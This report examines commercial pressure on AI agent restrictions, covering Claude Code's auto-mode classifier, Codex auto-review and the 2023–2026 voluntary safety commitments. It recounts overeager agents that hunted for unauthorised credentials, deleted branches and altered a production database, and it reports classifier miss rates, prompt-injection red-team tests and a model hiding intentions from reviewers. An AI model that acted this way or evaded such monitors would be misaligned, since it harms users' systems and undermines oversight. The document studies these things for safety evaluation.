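# Commercial pressure on AI agent restrictions and the difficulty of verifying voluntary safety commitments

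## What agent restrictions and voluntary safety commitments are

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, browsing the web or editing files. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that developers now connect their most capable models to software tools and whole computer environments instead of using them only to generate text or images. The companies that sell agents, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, limit what the agents may do. An agent restriction is any limit on what an agent may access or do without a person's consent.

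The same companies have made public promises about safety, many of which no law requires them to make or keep. Restrictions and promises belong together because restrictions can make an agent less useful to paying customers. Every approval a user must give slows the agent down, and every system it cannot reach limits the work it can do. This report covers what pushes companies to loosen restrictions and how outsiders could tell whether a company has kept its safety promises. The verification gap is the difference between what a company has promised and what an outsider can check.

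### One task, from request to push

When a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in the invoice dates, run the tests and push the code, the agent runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to search the project for the word "invoice". A program on the programmer's computer executes the call and returns the output to the model as new text, and the model writes the next call. Some restrictions act after the model writes a call but before the program executes it. Others limit what the computer can reach when it executes the call.

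The first few calls only read and search files, so Claude Code lets them run. When the model then tries to correct a source file, the programmer sees the first request for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in March 2026 Claude Code asked users by default before it ran commands or modified files.

Running the tests requires a command, so another request appears. Suppose the tests need a database and the database rejects the login. A careful colleague would ask for the right password. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. A token found this way may well open the database, but it may also belong to a different job, and nobody gave the agent permission to use it.

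The push sends the corrected code to a shared repository, where a team keeps the common copy of its code and the history of every change. Repositories hold parallel versions of the code, known as branches, and "push the code" leaves open which branch the programmer meant. A push to the branch on which the agent has been working disturbs almost nobody. A push straight to the main branch skips the review by colleagues, and a forced push can overwrite the history. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier and not the user decides whether each action may go ahead, make an exception for the working branch and block pushes to main and forced pushes over history. (A classifier here is a second AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked.)

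The agent in this example need not be malicious. Anthropic's log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted to change the structure of a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent worked towards the user's goal but went beyond what the user had authorised. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared branch as its own. In a prompt injection, an attacker diverts the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. A model may also pursue a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. In all four cases, the defence at this point is to block the action.

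### The kinds of restriction

A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Users can also write standing rules, such as one that lets a code formatter always run without a prompt. When there are many prompts, people tend to approve them without reading, a known side effect called approval fatigue. Claude Code has a flag, "--dangerously-skip-permissions", for users who want no prompts at all. A setting like this, which removes permission prompts and puts no other check in their place, is a bypass mode.

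A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, so a destructive command can destroy only what is inside. It needs nobody's attention while the agent works, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability, and Anthropic notes that anything requiring access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. In the invoice task, the agent could make the edit and run most of the tests in a sandbox. It could not push the change unless somebody gave the sandbox access to the shared repository, which is on another machine.

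Limits on credentials and network access are narrower. A credential is a password, token or key that opens an account or service, and an agent that has one can do whatever it permits. The user or the company can give the agent only the credentials it needs for the current task, or forbid it to look for others. They can also limit network access by separating trusted destinations from untrusted ones. In auto mode, the classifier at first treats only the repository in which the user is working as trusted, but users can add their own cloud storage, code-hosting organisation or internal services. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent prepared a command to post a script to GitHub Gist, an outside service for sharing snippets of code, to get help with debugging. Auto mode is designed to block such an upload because the user may regard the script as confidential.

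Monitoring means that a person or program watches what the agent does. A monitor that reviews actions only afterwards can report damage but not prevent it, while one that checks each action beforehand can block it, as a permission prompt does, without involving a person. The classifier in auto mode works this way. Anthropic pairs it with a probe that scans incoming material, such as web pages and command output, and attaches a warning for the agent when a passage resembles a prompt injection.

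Limited release takes effect before any task begins. The developer gives a model only to its own staff, testers or selected customers, or withholds one capability from the public version. The programmer with the invoice bug would then have either no agent to use or a less capable one.

Different people can lift these restrictions. A programmer can switch off the prompts with a single flag, and an employer can decide which credentials its staff hand over. Only the developer decides on release and default settings. The defaults matter a good deal because they apply to everyone who never changes them.

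### Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to make or keep. A company may make one alone, in a policy document or announcement, or jointly with competitors, often at a government's invitation. Some joint commitments are explicitly temporary. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments said they intended them to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, according to the text OpenAI published on its website.

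Many of the most important promises about dangerous capabilities are in safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a company sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) calls these documents frontier safety policies and defines them as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying state-of-the-art models at an acceptable level.

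The Seoul commitments of 2024, archived in full in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), show how such a framework is supposed to work. The company first assesses a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explains how it arrived at them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It describes the measures that will keep the risk below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or better protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also states what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no measure can achieve this,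 it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. This last commitment applies directly to release, the restriction that only the developer controls.

Three companies had detailed frameworks before the Seoul commitments, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024): Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework). Later frameworks vary. Another edition of the study notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe, while xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores. Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from version 1.0 of September 2023 to version 3.4.

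### The joint commitments, 2023 to 2026

Four joint documents recur in discussions of what AI companies have promised.

The White House commitments of July 2023 consist of eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. For security, they agreed to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who find and report flaws. For trust, they agreed to give users ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what each significant new model can and cannot do, research societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and use advanced AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. Promises about particular models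 apply only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others already released at the time. Agents come up briefly in the passage on red-teaming, where the companies promise to give significant attention to the effects of tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems.

The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories reaffirmed all eight subjects of the 2023 list as current best practice. The main addition was a promise by each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories also promised to assign internal responsibilities and resources for carrying out the framework, and to be public about how they carry it out, with exceptions for sensitive information. The commitments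 cover "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Like the 2023 commitments, they contain nothing on permission prompts or sandboxes.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It covers internal controls on advanced models and how internal teams, outside auditors and company boards check those controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, a point that directly concerns agents.

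Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that led to it, and covers the evaluation of advanced models, accountability and incident reporting. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and says the statement is open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the company Sakana AI.

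Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the first fifteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. MLex (2025) reported the four additions to the Seoul list.

| Document | First company signatories | Companies that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability; July 2024: Apple |
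| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI; Canada: Cohere; China: Zhipu.ai; France: Mistral AI; South Korea: Naver, Samsung Electronics; United Arab Emirates: G42, Technology Innovation Institute | February 2025: 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | |
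| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; Sakana AI on the Canadian list only | |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all four rows. Google and Meta signed the first three documents but not the Paris Call. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the governments of the United States and China had not signed it either. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

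## How approval prompts in coding agents gave way to automatic approval

Between March and August 2026, Anthropic removed most of the permission prompts from Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It published a lot of data in the process, so readers can examine more closely than in most cases what a developer gains by loosening a restriction and how that affects safety.

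### Prompts and the ways around them

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, reports that under the old default, Claude Code asked for approval before changing files, running shell commands (text instructions to the computer's operating system), or reading files outside the folder where it started. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes that default as safe but says it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

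Users approved nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97% in August. These rates do not prove that people had stopped reading, because most prompts probably concern routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive reviewer would approve those too. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, though this gap may partly reflect that a plan contains more to disagree with.

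The settings files are firmer evidence because they record users' deliberate choices to remove prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed all shell commands and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic treats these two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

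OpenAI found much the same among users of Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated users switch to full access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands without understanding them. Within OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". For many people, then, the prompts had stopped restricting the agent well before either company offered a replacement.

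### Auto mode as an option

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. An administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic presented it as a middle option between approval prompts and bypass mode, and still recommended using it in isolated environments.

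Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's engineering post of March, and sends only the third to the classifier. The first tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and actions that match a user's narrow standing rules. These run immediately. Auto mode suspends broad rules, including those for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The second tier is edits to files inside the project folder, which go unchecked on the reasoning that the programmer can review and undo them later through version control. The classifier checks everything else: shell commands, web requests, external tools, file operations outside the project, and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

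The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs. If it is to block, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only the rest need the slower and more expensive reasoning.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It deliberately withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the output of tools, where an attacker could have planted instructions. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic tried including the withheld text, but the classifier did worse on the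 overeager actions in its test set. When the company withheld the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, which is a narrower test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. The classifier compares the action with a list of block rules (more than twenty in March), then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user has said. It also enforces boundaries the user sets in conversation, such as "don't push", but Anthropic's documentation warns that a boundary can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained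 it.

After a block, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of trying to bypass the block. Auto mode pauses and the prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Because an unattended run has no user to answer prompts, the March version ended the run when it reached either limit. According to the documentation as of late November 2026, the blocked action fails and the agent continues working.

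Anthropic has also changed the rules. In March, the default rules blocked a push straight to the main branch. By November, they allowed a push to any branch of the repository the user is working in, including main, subject to content checks and any protections on the repository. The agent fixing the invoice bug could now push its correction to main without asking. Other rules became stricter over the same months. The classifier now checks whether the destination of a push is public, and it blocks sending secrets to an outside service even if the user approves it in conversation. Because the rules behind "auto mode" change from version to version, any test of it applies only to the version tested.

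### The error rates of March

A classifier of this kind can block a harmless action (a false positive), which wastes the user's time, or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Anthropic measured false positives on ordinary tool calls by its own employees, and false negatives on a small set of real overeager actions and a larger set of artificial attempts to send confidential data out.

| Test set | Number of actions | What counts as an error | First stage alone | Both stages |
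|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data theft | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The last two columns show the trade-off between convenience and safety. Adding the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 21, but raises the share of overeager actions that get through by a factor of about 2.6. If Anthropic had shipped the first stage alone, it would have caught more overeager actions but blocked about one harmless action in twelve. That would have been very annoying to work with and might well have driven people back to bypass mode.

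The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise because it represents about nine of only 52 actions. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a forced push that the user had never mentioned.

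In its March post, Anthropic described auto mode as a clear improvement for someone in bypass mode, because it stops most dangerous actions, but acknowledged that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. The company said it had built the feature for people who were skipping prompts and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the trouble.

### From option to default

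On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported on the day itself that the change had taken effect. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computation, which removed one reason to prefer bypass mode. Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through cloud providers had to opt in at first. By late November, the documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions, such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

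On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

The August change mainly replaced prompts for people who still had them, a different group from the one Anthropic had designed auto mode for in March. Users who had never picked a mode moved from prompts to auto mode automatically. Those who had already set another default, including bypass mode, kept it and at most saw one question about switching. Users could also still start sessions with the bypass flag, because it overrides the default. To justify the new default on safety grounds, Anthropic therefore had to show that auto mode was better than prompts as people really used them, a stronger claim than the one it had made in March.

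### The commercial case

Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that across all Claude Code use, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

Her customer stories show the value of the extra time. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at ten in the evening. It worked until five, and the engineer found three pull requests waiting in the morning. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic sells more usage when an agent works through the night, and the customer is also pleased.

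The 25% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because adopters chose auto mode themselves. Teams that already gave agents large, well-defined tasks had the most reason to choose it, and they might have produced more pull requests than other teams under any setting. Pull request counts also don't measure code quality. Self-selection doesn't affect the ninefold figure, but that figure mostly restates the change, since removing prompts is bound to lengthen the time between them.

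Some of these enthusiastic customers still check sensitive work by hand. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each call himself. The Nuro engineer does the same when Claude Code is about to post a code review in his name. In its August announcement, Anthropic also recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

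### The study of 1,053 testers

The main evidence that auto mode is safer than prompts comes from an experiment. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

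The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
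| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers had stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through (bottom right of the table). Adding a tired human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have helped very little in this study, because the two together would still have missed 110.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This is the best evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, because the right answer to these commands was always no. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

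Total harm depends on how many dangerous commands agents attempt, as well as on the share that get through. Auto mode allows longer runs with less supervision, so agents may attempt more dangerous commands than they would under prompts. Out of every 1,053 dangerous commands, people let 910 through and auto mode lets 116 through. Auto mode therefore lets more through in total only if agents attempt more than about 7.8 times as many (910 / 116).

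If dangerous attempts grew in step with the 25% rise in pull requests, auto mode would let through only about 145 commands, compared with 910. The ninefold increase in time between interruptions is larger than 7.8, but it measures how long an agent runs before it stops for a person. An agent can run nine times longer without attempting nine times as many dangerous commands per working day. Anthropic's announcement does not include the number of attempts in either mode.

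The margin also depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who stops half of all dangerous commands misses 50%, compared with 11% for auto mode, which lowers the break-even point to about 4.5. If the reviewer stops 89%, the break-even point falls to 1, and any increase in attempts makes auto mode the worse choice. The calculation also counts all commands equally, although deleting a customer database is a much worse mistake than deleting a scratch file.

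### How far the evidence reaches

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to read the prompts, and the 13.6% may understate how well programmers protect their own projects. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the ranking would probably hold even after a large correction.

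In addition to the experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, that nobody had explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

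These are real projects, so the objection about the testers does not apply, but the comparison covers only flagged sessions. The share of all sessions that end in serious harm also depends on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session, and the announcement does not include those rates. If they flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two shares would be equal. Auto mode was also still optional in May and June, so its users may have differed from other users in skill or in the kind of work they did. In auto mode's favor, its sessions probably run longer and contain more actions, which gives each one more opportunity to go wrong.

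Two outside organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on a second set that Anthropic had never received. On the second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The exercise is good evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. As Anthropic points out, it does not show how often the classifier misses attacks in everyday use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

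Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that it withheld from Anthropic, running each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. In Codex, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on, and in 19.03% with full access. But only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average even in bypass mode, without a classifier, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. The reviewer made a visible difference in Codex because the model was more vulnerable without it. Anthropic also notes that the test left out safeguards built into both companies' browser extensions, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer. Zero successes in 720 attempts also does not establish a rate of zero, particularly when the attempts repeat only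 72 scenarios.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests and decided what to publish from them, which makes outside work more valuable but is no reason to disregard the results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions on AmPermBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks. They describe these tasks as a different workload from Anthropic's real traffic, and not as a contradiction of Anthropic's 17%. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that his attack had succeeded against auto mode in most of a small number of runs (described in Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, and Crosley, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*).

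Neither result overturns the study of the testers. Ji and colleagues did their work in April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier with Apollo's help, and their abstract doesn't mention human reviewers facing the same tasks. People who approve a clearly dangerous command five times out of six may do no better with an ambiguous one. But the independent results do show that the 89% figure doesn't describe auto mode in general. It applies to obviously dangerous commands, and Anthropic's own March analysis had already found the classifier weak when the user's consent is unclear.

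Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, came to a similar view the day after the announcement. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, which is an argument for a sandbox. In August, Anthropic compared auto mode only with prompts and bypass mode, not with a sandbox.

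### How Codex handles approval

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox on the user's computer, by default with no network access and permission to write only to the active workspace. Within those limits, it edits files and runs routine commands without asking. It asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond them, for instance to download something or change a file elsewhere.

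OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") describes three modes. "Ask for approval" sends the user each request to cross the boundary. "Approve for me", also known as Auto-review, sends these requests to a second AI agent instead. "Full access" removes both the boundary and the approvals. OpenAI advises users to start with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the desktop app, they must enable the other two modes in the settings before they can select them.

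OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because changing the reviewer does not expand the sandbox. OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing context. The extra material may help the reviewer understand a request, but it also exposes it to text that Anthropic chose to withhold from its classifier. Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

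Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but the automatic reviewer allowed 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way forward in 4 of the refused cases and stopped to ask in 3. Stops for human approval in this snapshot therefore fell from 720 to 3, a factor of 240, which the researchers round to about 200.

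On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run outside code or send data out. These percentages cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's because each company built its own tests. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers had managed to mislead the reviewer, and that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. The data company Snowflake, whose coding agent CoCo also has a classifier-based auto mode, similarly warns customers in *Permission modes* that the mode "isn't a security boundary".

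The two large developers therefore agree about the problem and mostly about the remedy, but OpenAI's documentation still names the user as the default reviewer. OpenAI can keep a person in that role because the sandbox has already removed most of the prompts. In its snapshot, only 7.2% of actions reached the sandbox boundary. This weakens the argument that developers must choose between endless prompts and automatic approval. It does not show that Codex users are safer, because they also approve requests carelessly or switch to full access, and OpenAI has published no equivalent of the study of 1,053 testers.

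### A looser restriction and a less safe agent

Anthropic loosened a restriction on Claude Code when it made auto mode the default. Claude Code now runs most shell commands without a person's approval. Anthropic advertises this as the benefit of auto mode, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

The safety data bear on a separate claim, that users became less safe. For clearly dangerous commands, the data favour auto mode over the prompts as people actually answered them, by a margin large enough to withstand most of the objections above. They are much less informative about programmers who did read their prompts, requests where consent is ambiguous, and total harm once agents run for hours unattended. Critics who cite the missing prompts as proof of lower safety assume that the prompts worked, and for most people they evidently did not. Anthropic's statement that auto mode "matched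 or outperformed manual review" on every measure is accurate for the measures it chose. Those measures do not cover the October extension to most Claude apps, since Anthropic notes in the same announcement that its data come only from Claude Code.

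## Why competition pushes developers to widen agent access

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so Anthropic would have good reason to remove most of them even without competitors. A developer might remove prompts because users dislike interruptions, because longer tasks make each interruption more disruptive, or because it may lose customers to a less strict rival. These causes are easy to confuse because they all lead to fewer prompts, but they call for different remedies. Fewer, better-chosen prompts might satisfy impatient users but would do little for a company losing sales to a rival with no prompts.

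### Impatience, long tasks and rivals

People get impatient with approval prompts even when they are unlikely to switch to a competitor such as Anthropic. Some of OpenAI's own staff, for example, wrote overly broad rules to avoid these prompts in Codex.

When an agent asks for approval, its work stops until someone answers. Someone watching a ten-minute task can answer in seconds, but the Nuro engineer who left an agent working overnight would have lost nearly the whole night to a prompt in the first few minutes. As models improve, people leave them alone for longer, so the same prompt wastes more time even if people are no less patient. The developer also loses money while the agent waits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from Anthropic's prospectus that its revenue comes largely from consumption, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. An agent that waits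 all night for approval therefore brings in almost nothing, while the data centre costs about the same.

Competitive pressure comes from customers who compare products. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (September 2026) contrasted two launches. Anthropic told customers that its new models would trigger 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic evidently sees fewer interruptions as a selling point. But these safeguards screen for dangerous subjects and are not permission prompts. A more accurate filter would also intervene less often without being looser.

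The developers probably already have the data to separate the causes. If users switch off prompts as often in five-minute tasks as in three-hour ones, impatience is enough to explain it. The time lost to waiting also matters if users switch them off much more often in long tasks. A developer could make the comparison more reliable by assigning the default at random, since people who plan long tasks may differ from other users in other ways.

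Detecting the effect of competition requires knowing where dissatisfied customers go. Some who find prompts annoying only complain or use the agent less, while others start paying a rival. Anthropic changed its default later for Enterprise customers than for others, so the two groups can be compared. If departures to Codex fell on the other plans after their default changed, but not among Enterprise customers still on the old default, competition would be the likely explanation. Internal documents in which Anthropic justified the change by pointing to a rival's product would also be good evidence.

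Public evidence better supports impatience and delays than competition as reasons for reducing permission prompts. OpenAI still recommended manual approval for most Codex tasks after Anthropic had changed its default, so it did not immediately follow Anthropic in loosening restrictions. Codex's sandbox makes this a weaker test of competition, though, because it leaves OpenAI with far fewer prompts to remove.

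### Revenue and the stock market

AI companies often report a run rate, or annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the analyst Patience (2026) gives Anthropic's run rate for May and attributes its growth mainly to business customers and Claude Code. A more recent figure comes from Anthropic's amended prospectus, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

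| Company | Amount | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $47 billion run rate | Late May 2026 | Analyst's report |
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion in revenue, or about $67.8 billion if multiplied by four | July to September 2026 | Company filing |
| OpenAI | Close to $50 billion annualised | End of September 2026 | Chief financial officer, on the record |
| OpenAI | $50 billion annualised | End of November 2026 | Unnamed people, in The Wall Street Journal |

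The filing is the most reliable of these sources, because a company that misstates its revenue in a prospectus faces legal consequences. The amounts are not strictly comparable, since four times a quarter's revenue is a different measure from a month-end run rate. Run rates can also overstate annual revenue. OpenAI puts its advertising business at $3 billion a year, but its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that the company had extrapolated this from Cyber Monday alone, according to UDN's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收* ("OpenAI pushes for high revenue before listing"). Even so, Anthropic is very probably ahead. One of the unnamed people also said that OpenAI's November figure was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter.

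Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after it sold about 980 million of them at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially in June. Its executives are aiming to go public in 2027 as they work on safety concerns and wait out an uncertain economy, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) reports that Friar, the CFO, told employees in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 if not sooner.

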